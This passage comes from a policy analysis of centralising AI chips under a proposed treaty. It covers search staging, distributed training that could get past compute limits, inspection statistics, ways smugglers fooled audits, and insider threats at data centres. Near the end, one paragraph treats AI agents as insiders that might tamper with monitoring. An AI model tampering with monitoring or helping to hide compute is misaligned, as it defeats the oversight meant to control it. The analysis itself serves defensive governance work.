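| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Uncertain |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Hard |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | No search planned |

Inspectors would go to the biggest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. If most chips are in large clusters, as the authors expect, starting there would bring the majority under supervision within days.

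The drawback of a staged approach is that owners further down the list would have time to prepare. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Private owners would have time too, and both groups would have warning well before the agreement takes effect, because negotiating a treaty takes months or years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before then, but that would leave out the smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

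The two-year stage also conflicts with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to register and gather every cluster above the limit. One way to reconcile the two may be to require owners to report immediately and give the authorities two years to find those who don't. But a country could hardly certify on day 120 that its register was complete if it expected to keep finding clusters for another 20 months. A hidden cluster of just under 100 H100s could also reach the banned training level in about four months, long before the search ends.

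The authors defend staging by pointing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The comparison is awkward because Article V would forbid unregistered clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which the authors also expect to be hard to find. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would leave more chips outside the large sites.

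### The cost to universities and small firms

Scher and colleagues don't consider remote use "overly onerous". That seems fair for a company that only needs computing capacity, but remote use would be harder for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises or a laboratory that experiments on the hardware itself. Universities whose AI chips share a building with ordinary processors might also have to separate the two, because Article V discourages mixed sites. Scher and colleagues concede that separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

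The limit is also tighter than it sounds, because newer chips are more powerful. Rahman (2026), a researcher at MIRI, gives figures for a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB200 system in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* They imply that eight of these chips are equivalent to about 18 H100s and have 1,536 GB of memory, so a laboratory with one eight-chip server of that generation would exceed the limit on both measures. Rahman argues that the memory limit would spare standard research machines. This is true of an eight-chip H100 server, which has 640 GB, but not of its successors.

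For the largest academic projects, the limit on training would matter more than the location of the chips. In August 2026, for example, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. A foundation donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the plan was to use 11 GB200 racks, equal to about 1,800 H100s, for some 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly three times the proposed limit on training, so the run would need a special exemption even in a declared site. A government could centralise chips without adopting that limit, and projects like Marin could then continue.

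Small owners would be more likely to cooperate if they were paid. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips, or let owners keep them and subsidise their electricity at the new site. Governments might also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody could repair and hide them. In the United States, the Constitution would require compensation if the government seized chips for public use.

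A purchase scheme would have to compete with smugglers. At the prices smuggled systems fetch in China, 16 H100s bought for $500,000 could sell for $750,000 to $1 million, before brokers take their cut. A government that offered second-hand value might get chips only from honest owners. Paying the original price for all 200,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $6 billion. Letting owners keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely would be cheaper, and would give them something to lose if they were caught hiding others.

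### Training across hidden sites

Even a very successful search could leave many chips outside. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so finding 99% of them would still leave 200,000. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That number would shrink as old chips wore out, but only if smugglers couldn't replace them.

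Scattered chips used to be of little use for training large models. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires the fast links inside a data centre. In newer methods, each site works alone for longer and then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model, so ordinary internet connections can carry the traffic. Training this way is less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

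The largest documented run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% to Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did somewhat worse on several tests of common-sense reasoning. Rahman estimates that training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the proposed limit.

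A public run in May and June 2026 was much smaller. Volunteers helped the company Pluralis train a model with 8 billion parameters for 40 days, using 3.08 × 10^22 operations, according to *Agora* (2026).

These projects operated openly, so they show little about how long a secret one would last. Participants in Covenant-72B were also each expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would put them over the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. However, Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed the proposed training limit using only sites too small to require registration. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments, and its results are least certain for the largest runs.

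Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest runs in data centres. It expected internet runs to grow quickly but not to catch up this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper, is more pessimistic about the longer term and warns that the largest runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. Internet runs could reach Article V's training limit without catching up, because the limit is far below the largest runs. Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two of it.

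Distributed training weakens the original argument for 16 chips, because one cluster of that size would need two years on its own, but several working together could be faster. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips might combine for a large training run, so even fairly small data centres might need monitoring.

### MIRI's answer on detection

The first version of the draft already banned chips in different places from working together without registration, but MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that such a ban may not be enforceable. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

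MIRI responded by adding the memory limit, which restricts the size of model each unregistered site can handle. In April 2026, it estimated that the limit would force an evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. A month later, Rahman estimated that one such run would cost about 50% more.

MIRI also expects the initial search to leave few chips for a secret network, and whistleblowers or short-notice inspections to expose any network that remained. It considers it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. Rahman is more cautious in rating the measures he recommends:

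| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

MIRI's confidence seems reasonable for private groups. A company with hundreds of hidden sites would need to buy many chips and employ technicians to maintain them, any of whom could report it. A smaller network would have fewer potential witnesses. The rating for the register also assumes that chips can prove where they are, which today's chips can't reliably do.

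Chips hidden by a state are harder to find because its own officials would be running the search. A government could leave a military site off the register, block an investigation or choose staff who were unlikely to talk. Scher and colleagues accept that centralisation may not give other countries enough assurance if a state undermines its own search, so they would add foreign intelligence and inspections. Without these checks, a country could move nearly all its privately owned chips into declared sites, where it might later seize them, while keeping a secret stock of its own.

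## How the number of sites affects counting and inspection

Centralisation makes it easier to check that chips stay in their declared sites, mainly because inspectors can visit every site and monitor each one permanently. It helps less with random checks, because the number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the number of sites.

### What inspectors do

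Scher and Thiergart describe the basic method as establishing where the chips are at one point in time and then making sure they remain monitored. To locate the chips, inspectors choose entries from the register at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. This sample has to come from the register, because a missing chip can't turn up in a sample taken from the racks. Inspectors should also open some racks at random and check the chips against the register, which could reveal chips that the operator never registered.

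Inspectors then confirm the identity of each chip in the sample. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study also includes examining chips for tampering and auditing the site's security. MIRI thinks such inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear weapons treaty.

A chip that the operator can't produce may have been smuggled, but it may also be away for repair, or a technician may have moved it without updating the register. If 1% of the chips were legitimately absent on a given day, a sample of 150 would typically include one or two of them. Inspectors would have to trace each one, so a visit could take much longer than the count itself.

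### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and that inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in place, so the probability that all *n* do is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In a hypothetical stock of a million chips, if 20,000 (2%) are missing, 150 random checks will detect the loss about 95% of the time. If only 1,000 (0.1%) are missing, 150 checks will detect it about 14% of the time, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of chips missing.

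The total number of chips barely affects a sample's chance of detecting a given percentage loss, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A sample of 150 would be about as likely to detect a 2% loss from ten million chips as from one million.

Random checks are a poor way to find very small losses. If 16 chips (the limit in MIRI's draft agreement) went missing from a million, inspectors would need to check about 170,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing. It would be easier to stop those chips as they leave the site.

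The formula also assumes that each check gives independent information. But the smugglers in the largest cases dealt in whole servers. If an eight-chip server is missing, inspectors learn little more from checking for all eight chips than from checking for one. A sample of 150 chips should therefore come from 150 different servers. Finally, the formula assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake.

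### When fewer sites help

Suppose the million chips are divided equally among 500 sites and inspectors can visit 50 sites a year. Smugglers take 20,000 chips by emptying ten sites. If the inspectors choose sites at random, they have about a 65% chance of visiting at least one empty site that year. Over three years the chance rises to 96%, but the chips may have been in use elsewhere for most of that time.

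If the same chips are in five sites of 200,000 each, inspectors can visit all five. A loss of 20,000 chips from one site would be a tenth of its stock, and inspectors making 30 checks there would discover it about 96% of the time.

Having fewer sites makes little difference to the chance of discovering a loss if the missing chips are spread evenly. Each of the 500 sites would then be missing 40 of its 2,000 chips. Three checks at each of the 50 sites visited, or 150 in total, would give a 95% chance of discovery. Thirty checks at each of five sites would give the same chance. The main benefits of having five sites would be less travel and less permanent monitoring equipment.

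The number of sites matters most when a moderate number of chips disappear from one site. If 1,000 chips disappear from one of 500 sites, inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting that site that year. With five sites, they could detect the loss 95% of the time by making 600 checks at each site.

| Chips missing (illustrative) | Chance of discovery: 500 sites, 50 visited | Chance of discovery: five sites, all visited |
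|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from as few sites as possible | 65% | 96%, with 30 checks per site |
| 20,000 spread evenly over all sites | 95%, with 3 checks per site visited | 95%, with 30 checks per site |
| 1,000 from one site | 10% | 95%, with 600 checks per site |

Smugglers who understood these odds would take chips from a few of the 500 sites and hope that inspectors didn't visit those sites. Centralisation removes that option because inspectors can visit every site. A regulator could get the same benefit without moving chips with ten times as many inspectors.

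Electricity records would also help inspectors find empty sites. A site with 2,000 H100s uses about 1.4 megawatts before cooling, and an empty one uses almost nothing. If the records narrowed the search to 100 suspicious sites that included all ten empty ones, 50 random visits among them would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one empty site. An operator could respond by running heaters or old chips to keep up the site's electricity use, or by removing only some of the chips.

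Another problem with having many sites is that an operator can show the same chips twice. If inspectors announce a visit to one site, the operator could fill empty racks there with chips from another site and return them afterwards. Inspectors could prevent this by arriving at all the operator's sites on the same day, which is practical with five sites but not with 500. They could also compare the chip identities recorded at different sites, if the operator couldn't change them.

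### Counting racks and identifying chips

In May 2025 the United States announced an agreement to sell large numbers of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The researcher Lennart Heim estimated that one planned campus in Abu Dhabi could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, dismissed the risk of diversion. He said that to verify where the chips were, "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks" (quoted in ChinaTalk, *About That AI Middle East Deal*). He repeated the argument at a conference that June, saying that racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and "don't walk out doors" (Alper, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, 2025).

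Sacks was right that racks are hard to steal unnoticed from a working data centre, and a count would reveal a missing one. But a freight company can ship racks despite their size, as the alleged shipments in the Super Micro case illustrate.

A rack count also doesn't show what is inside the racks. ChinaTalk objects, partly by quoting an answer from OpenAI's o3 model, that someone can slide chips out of a rack in minutes and replace them with cheap blanks, and that an auditor who looked only at the enclosure wouldn't notice the swap. At the Abu Dhabi campus, 2.5 million chips in racks of 72 would fill about 35,000 racks. Inspectors could count those racks in a few days, but they would learn very little about the chips inside.

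Checking serial numbers isn't enough if the labels can be moved. According to the Justice Department, before the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's warehouse, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial number stickers to replica servers and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the inspection to December 2025. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list of purchases could have found that every number matched.

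Inspections also depend on the auditors' conduct. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors say that one of Super Micro's own auditors was elsewhere enjoying himself at the front company's expense when he should have been at another inspection.

In a working data centre, inspectors can switch on a server and read the ID stored in each chip. This would expose an empty case, but the operator controls the software that reports the IDs and could make it show false ones.

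A stronger test uses the secret key that some chips contain. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to produce a response that the inspector can check against the manufacturer's records. Someone who knew only the serial number couldn't produce the response. An operator could pass the number over a network to the real chip in another country and relay its answer, so inspectors should first disconnect the server from the network. Someone who had extracted the chip's key could still defeat this test, as well as a remote location check.

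Inspectors could also time a calculation. They would disconnect the server, give it a task chosen that morning, and measure how long it took. A replica couldn't do the task, and an older chip in a newer chip's case would take too long. This tests the capacity a regulator cares about, even if the operator has copied the chip's identity.

Such tests disrupt large sites less than small ones. A site with 25,000 servers can take 150 out of service for an hour with little effect, while a laboratory with three servers would lose a third of its capacity whenever inspectors tested one.

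### Keeping watch between visits

A count shows only which chips were present that day. An operator who expects one visit a year could remove chips the day after an inspection and have almost twelve months to replace them or invent an explanation. Continuous monitoring is meant to let inspectors rely on an old count by showing them whether any chips have left since.

Seals are the cheapest form of monitoring. A tamper-evident seal carries a unique number and breaks when someone opens the sealed door or case. Seals work well on crates of unused chips and on emergency exits, but badly on servers in daily use, because technicians would regularly have to break them to make repairs.

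In a working data hall, inspectors would therefore depend more on cameras and exit checks. Guards could scan people and vehicles leaving the building, and check that the register lists an approved removal for any chip going out. The cameras would need to send their recordings to the inspectors in a form the operator couldn't alter, or a dishonest operator could supply old footage.

The number of inspectors needed depends on how many doors they have to watch. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since there are 168 hours in a week and people need holidays. One such post at each of 500 sites would require 2,500 employees, while one at each of five sites would require 25. But a larger site probably has several buildings and many exits. If each of the five sites needed ten posts, they would require 250 employees in total. Centralisation would still cut staff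 by 90%, compared with a 99% cut in the number of sites.

A failure of the monitoring system is more serious at a large site. If the cameras stop working for a night at a site with 2,000 chips, inspectors can recount everything. At a site with 200,000, they would probably have to check a sample, and even a sample of 150 would have a 5% chance of missing a loss of 4,000 chips. Dividing a large site into separate halls, each with its own cameras and exit checks, would keep a fault in one hall from putting the whole count in doubt.

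### Failed chips as a way out

A large data centre sends many broken chips out for repair, replacement or disposal. This gives smugglers a route that random checks may not detect. If someone records a working chip as broken and removes it, the operator will delete it from the register, so the register will still match the racks.

The size of this flow depends on the failure rate, for which public evidence is limited. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips and chip memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model roughly 200 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every interruption had required a new chip, the site would have replaced about 8% of its chips in a year. The true replacement rate could be lower, because a restart fixes some faults. Newer chips may also fail at a different rate.

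If 5% of chips failed each year, a site with 200,000 chips would replace 10,000 annually, or about 27 a day. Smugglers who reported one false failure for every ten real ones could remove 1,000 chips a year. Technicians may also replace a whole board when one chip on it fails, so working chips would leave with the broken one.

Large sites make this kind of fraud easier to detect statistically. With 10,000 expected failures a year, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 200, so an extra 1,000 would stand out. At a site with 2,000 chips, inspectors would expect 100 failures, give or take 20, and might not notice an extra ten.

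That advantage assumes that the regulator knows the normal failure rate, which varies with the chips' age, model, cooling and workload. A regulator with 500 sites could estimate the normal rate by comparing many similar ones, but a regulator with only five, each of a different age and design, might have no good comparison. If an operator had exaggerated failures from the start, its false rate would also look normal.

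Controlling each removal would be safer. An inspector could test every supposedly broken chip before it left the site, although intermittent faults are hard to reproduce. The site could then destroy the chip under observation, and the regulator would remove it from the register only afterwards, as in MIRI's draft agreement.

The manufacturer may want failed chips back to find out why they failed, which it can't do if they are destroyed on site. The site could instead ship them in sealed containers and have the manufacturer confirm the identity of each one. The regulator could also require that each failed chip is accounted for before its replacement enters the site. The manufacturer's confirmation would give inspectors a record from outside the site, but it would depend on the manufacturer's staff being honest.

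Centralisation makes these controls more practical. A site where 27 chips fail each day can justify a permanent testing room and a machine for destroying chips. If only two fail each week, the site would have to store them until the next inspection or send them elsewhere, and either choice adds a place where chips could disappear.

### How many inspectors there are

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, runs the closest existing service to a chip inspectorate. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total covers every kind of controlled product, so the number of checks on AI chips must be smaller.

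Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. In June 2025 the bureau had only 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the 2025 number at 11 and notes that individual officers often covered several countries. If 12 officers did 88% of that year's checks, each averaged about 135.

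The overseas staff has probably grown since. Kessler, who heads the bureau, put it at 25 in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to Congress that July. He was counting "enforcement officials", which may include people other than export control officers, so part of the increase could come from a broader definition. He asked for enough money to raise the number to 65. He also wanted to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and said it should be "orders of magnitude larger". Agency heads usually want bigger budgets, but the figures support his complaint that the staff is overstretched.

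For comparison, 25 people would be fully occupied keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at five sites. Random checks would take less labour. At an assumed ten minutes per chip, the 3,000 checks in the earlier example would take 500 hours, or about two weeks for a team of six. Travelling among 50 sites could easily take longer than the checks.

More visits would achieve little if nobody acted on the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks that the bureau had selected in China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open in the bureau's records, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the Chinese parties to a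 watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software couldn't alert them to overdue checks.

With fewer sites, managers would have fewer files to follow. If there were only five national data centres, an overdue inspection at one of them would be hard to overlook. But a neglected file would also matter more, since it could concern 200,000 chips.

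The Bureau of Industry and Security's workload is growing. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. The rule gives officials more information about buyers before shipment, but someone still has to visit the sites afterwards.

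Inspectors also need permission to enter. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told ChinaTalk in 2022 that the bureau had two people in China to visit sites. He said the Chinese government decided whether they could do their jobs.

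## Staff with access to the chips

Technicians, guards and system administrators are in a data centre every day, unlike inspectors. Gathering chips into a few large sites would leave fewer of these staff to vet and supervise, but each of them could reach more chips. Which effect matters more depends on what a disloyal employee wants to do.

### What an insider could do

Theft is the most obvious danger, but it doesn't grow much with the size of the site. An employee has to get the chips out of the building, so exit searches, the weight of the servers and the risk of repeated trips all limit how many they can steal.

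An employee who helps others remove chips can cause larger losses than one who acts alone. A clerk might approve a false repair order, or a guard might wave a lorry through. The size of the loss then depends on how many chips the accomplices can transport before the next count.

Some insiders can do harm without touching a chip. Someone who falsifies records can hide thefts by others, and one inventory manager may be able to edit the register for a whole site. Someone who disables cameras or alters the reports sent to inspectors can leave inspectors unable to vouch for any chip under that system. The aim may be to run forbidden work on the chips rather than to remove them. This kind of harm therefore grows with the number of chips whose records or monitoring one person can tamper with.

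An employee could also damage equipment. Sabotage doesn't itself supply chips to anyone barred from having them, but it can hide a theft by leaving wreckage or disabling a camera. Saboteurs may not need to enter the site. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), they could halt a data centre through its water or power supply.

### The chance of a disloyal employee

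Suppose that each employee has a probability *p* of abusing access in a given year, and that one employee's conduct doesn't affect another's. The formula for random checks of chips works here too, so the chance of at least one disloyal employee among *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p* for data centre staff. The table assumes 0.1% a year, or one employee in a thousand, and a stock of a million chips. It also assumes that large sites need fewer staff per chip.

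| Arrangement | Total staff | Chance of at least one disloyal employee | Chips each can reach | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sites, 20 staff each | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Five sites, 200 staff each | 1,000 | 63% | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Five sites, each with ten compartments of 20 staff | 1,000 | 63% | 20,000 | 20,000 |

With 500 sites, there would be ten disloyal employees on average, and at least one is nearly certain. With five sites, the average falls to one, but each disloyal employee can reach 200,000 chips instead of 2,000. The expected reach, which is the average number of disloyal employees multiplied by the chips each can reach, therefore rises tenfold.

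The number of sites cancels out, so the expected reach equals the number of staff at each site, times *p*, times the total number of chips. It rises in the second row because 200 people can reach each chip instead of 20. It falls again in the third row because each site is divided so that only 20 people can reach any one chip.

Theft gives the opposite result. If each disloyal employee could steal 50 chips before someone noticed, the 500 sites would lose an average of 500 chips a year and the five sites only 50. On these assumptions, centralisation reduces theft by staff but makes interference with monitoring more serious unless the sites divide access.

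The chance of having at least one disloyal employee depends heavily on *p*, the chance that any one employee becomes disloyal in a given year. If *p* is 0.01%, the overall chance would be about 63% with 500 sites and 10% with five. If *p* is 1%, even the five sites would almost certainly have a disloyal employee.

Centralisation could also change *p*. A foreign intelligence service would have only 1,000 employees to study instead of 10,000, and each would be a more valuable recruit. If this extra attention made disloyalty ten times as likely, the five sites would have as many disloyal employees as the 500, each with access to a hundred times as many chips. Better pay and closer vetting could lower *p*, but nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

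### Vetting and two-person rules

If vetting halved *p*, the chance of having at least one disloyal employee at the five sites would fall from 63% to 39%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require cutting *p* by about nine-tenths. Centralisation makes thorough vetting more affordable, because the same budget can pay for ten times as much checking per person when it covers 1,000 people instead of 10,000.

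Vetting has a mixed record. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures at nuclear sites, banks, intelligence agencies and other guarded organisations. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a nuclear bomb, from a Russian plant where he had long been a trusted employee. A background check when he was hired could hardly have predicted the theft. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests.

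Watching for changes in behaviour may help more. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, supervisors or colleagues had worried about 97% of the insiders beforehand, and 92% of the cases followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. The study looked back at known saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many other employees behaved the same way and did no harm. A manager who acted on every such sign might accuse many innocent people. Handling complaints fairly and restraining bullying managers is cheaper, and Bunn and Sagan think it could considerably reduce the number of disgruntled staff.

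A two-person rule requires two people to be present for critical tasks, such as opening a server or changing a camera's settings. Under the table's assumptions, the chance that any site has two disloyal employees in the same year is about 8% with five sites and 9% with 500. The rule therefore greatly reduces the risk under both arrangements, and the number of sites makes little difference.

The number of sites affects whether a two-person rule is practical. If each round-the-clock post takes five employees, a site with 20 employees has only four people on duty at a time, and they could do only two jobs at once if they had to work in pairs. A site with 200 employees has about 40 on duty. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes the same point about nuclear guards and notes that those protecting Russia's nuclear weapons work under a three-person rule.

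The 8% figure is probably too low, because disloyal employees can recruit others. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in a database that RAND researchers published in 1990. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries with such material, none rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

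Criminals can also defeat a two-person rule by coercion. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers working together could open. In 2004, thieves took the managers' families hostage, made the managers help and left with £26 million. Vetting does not protect against this either, although requiring staff at a distant office to take part might.

### Compartments and separate monitoring staff

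Compartments restrict each employee to part of a site. They also strengthen the two-person rule, because two disloyal employees can defeat it only if both have access to the same chips. With ten compartments at each of the five sites, the chance of having two disloyal employees in the same compartment is about 1%.

Some staff need to cross the boundaries between compartments. Suppose that ten of the 200 employees at each site are administrators who can reach every chip there, while the other 190 are each confined to a compartment of 20,000 chips. The expected reach across the five sites would then be about 29,000 chips. Administrators would account for 10,000 of these, or about a third, although they make up 5% of the staff. A site would therefore benefit more from focusing vetting and supervision on them than from spreading the same effort evenly across staff.

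A different organisation could also run the monitoring. Suppose the regulator employs 20 monitoring staff at each site, in addition to the site's 200 operating staff. An operating employee who wanted to remove chips unnoticed would then need an accomplice among the monitors. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least one of the five sites has a disloyal operating employee is 63%, but the chance that at least one site has disloyal people in both groups is about 2%. Separate employment also makes it harder for a dishonest operator to order its own staff to mislead inspectors.

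The monitors and guards need supervision too. In the RAND database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether he was under investigation. A monitoring team should therefore not be able to read or change the records of checks on its own members.

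Physical safeguards are also weaker than they look. Bunn and Sagan report a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it. An unbroken seal on a server is therefore useful evidence against tampering only if cameras, records or a second person support it.

### How secure AI data centres are now

Recent studies give little direct evidence about these measures. They are mostly threat analyses and focus on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An insider can copy weights without moving any hardware, so protecting weights is a different task from protecting chips, although both depend on controlling the same staff.

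In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which describes insiders as a critical risk and finds that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. The draft covers only computing systems and leaves buildings, personnel and supply chains to another project, so it offers no guidance on how many people should have physical access to the chips.

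Servers contain small processors that let administrators restart them, update their firmware, and read their temperature and power use remotely. These processors work independently of the server's operating system. An administrator may therefore be able to interfere with thousands of machines, and with the readings that a monitor relies on, without entering the data hall.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls this layer of management systems a "blast radius multiplier", because one compromise can spread across a whole cluster. The think tank recommends isolating management networks and giving them the strictest level of protection. Locking the doors between halls would achieve much less if one account could control the servers in all of them.

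Centralisation may even give an administrator access to more than one site. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. If a single team administered all five sites in the example, one disloyal member could access a million chips. A regulator that wanted the five sites to be independent would need to separate their management accounts as well as their buildings.

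Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions and a "zero trust" approach, in which the system checks every user and device each time, even those already inside the network. They also recommend confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is working on it so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. This would protect a customer's model from disloyal staff, but it could also prevent inspectors from seeing what the chips are doing, unless the monitoring system had its own approved way of checking.

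*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It also argues that companies will spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. The paper draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Its conclusions are expert judgements, and it doesn't estimate how often insiders are involved.

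In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more optimistic about what is technically possible. It proposes sites built for inference (running finished models) and designed to withstand attacks by the most advanced states. Strict partitions would separate the systems, and some links would carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such sites today with proven technology. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

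Barnett and Scher conjecture that only a few locations could be secure enough against national insiders. RAND's proposal also suggests that such security is demanding, but the obstacle it identifies is inconvenience more than a shortage of suitable places. Fixed software would be a greater burden at a site where researchers often change their training code, so requiring this level of security everywhere might stop many lawful users from doing their work.

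In the United States, no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for all staff with access to AI data centres, according to the American Security Project. Sites that host federal systems must meet stricter conditions. The group's report also cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as common as breaches by outsiders, but the true ratio is uncertain because operators have no general duty to report physical intrusions.

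Operators seem to be taking the problem more seriously. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a data centre industry association, 61% of respondents ranked human threats, which include outsiders as well as staff, among their top concerns, ahead of ransomware at 58%. About 84% had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, and closer vetting of contractors was among the most common changes.

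AI systems could also become insiders. Guo and Tomlinson include AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in their discussion of insider threats. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, urges data centres to include them when considering insider threats. The staff formula would be a poor guide to this risk because copies of one model are not independent. If one copy tended to tamper with monitoring, the others probably would too, so requiring two copies to agree would add little protection.

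### Contractors and neighbours

The calculations so far include only a site's own staff, but many other people enter data centres. In colocation data centres, several companies rent space for their servers and share the building's power, cooling and network connections. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), these sites make up more than 90% of public data centres and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

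Shah and Feldman worry mainly about espionage. Short-term local contractors often replace servers, and a tenant's technicians may work close to a competitor's racks. Either could plant a device or swap a component. American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same building, and landlords rarely say who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which a tenant stole a model this way, so their article is better evidence of the opportunity for theft than of actual losses.

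Moving scattered chips into large sites could make this problem worse. If a site took in chips from 100 small owners, each owner might want to send someone to look after its equipment. If each of the five sites admitted 100 such visitors in addition to its 200 staff, the chance that at least one person with access was disloyal would rise from 63% to 78%.

The simplest remedy is to keep tenants out of the site. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let tenants use their chips remotely, so the site's own technicians could do all the physical work. Tenants would then have to trust the operator with their hardware and data. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from harmful code that either might run.

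Contractors are harder to exclude, since even a large site may not employ its own specialist for every cooling system or network switch. Contractors may also work at several sites. Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants, where he could move about without an escort, except in the vital areas. According to Bunn and Sagan, he had voiced militant views to colleagues, none of whom apparently reported them. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. There is no suggestion that he harmed a plant, but his case shows how one contractor can have access to many sites that regulators treat as separate.

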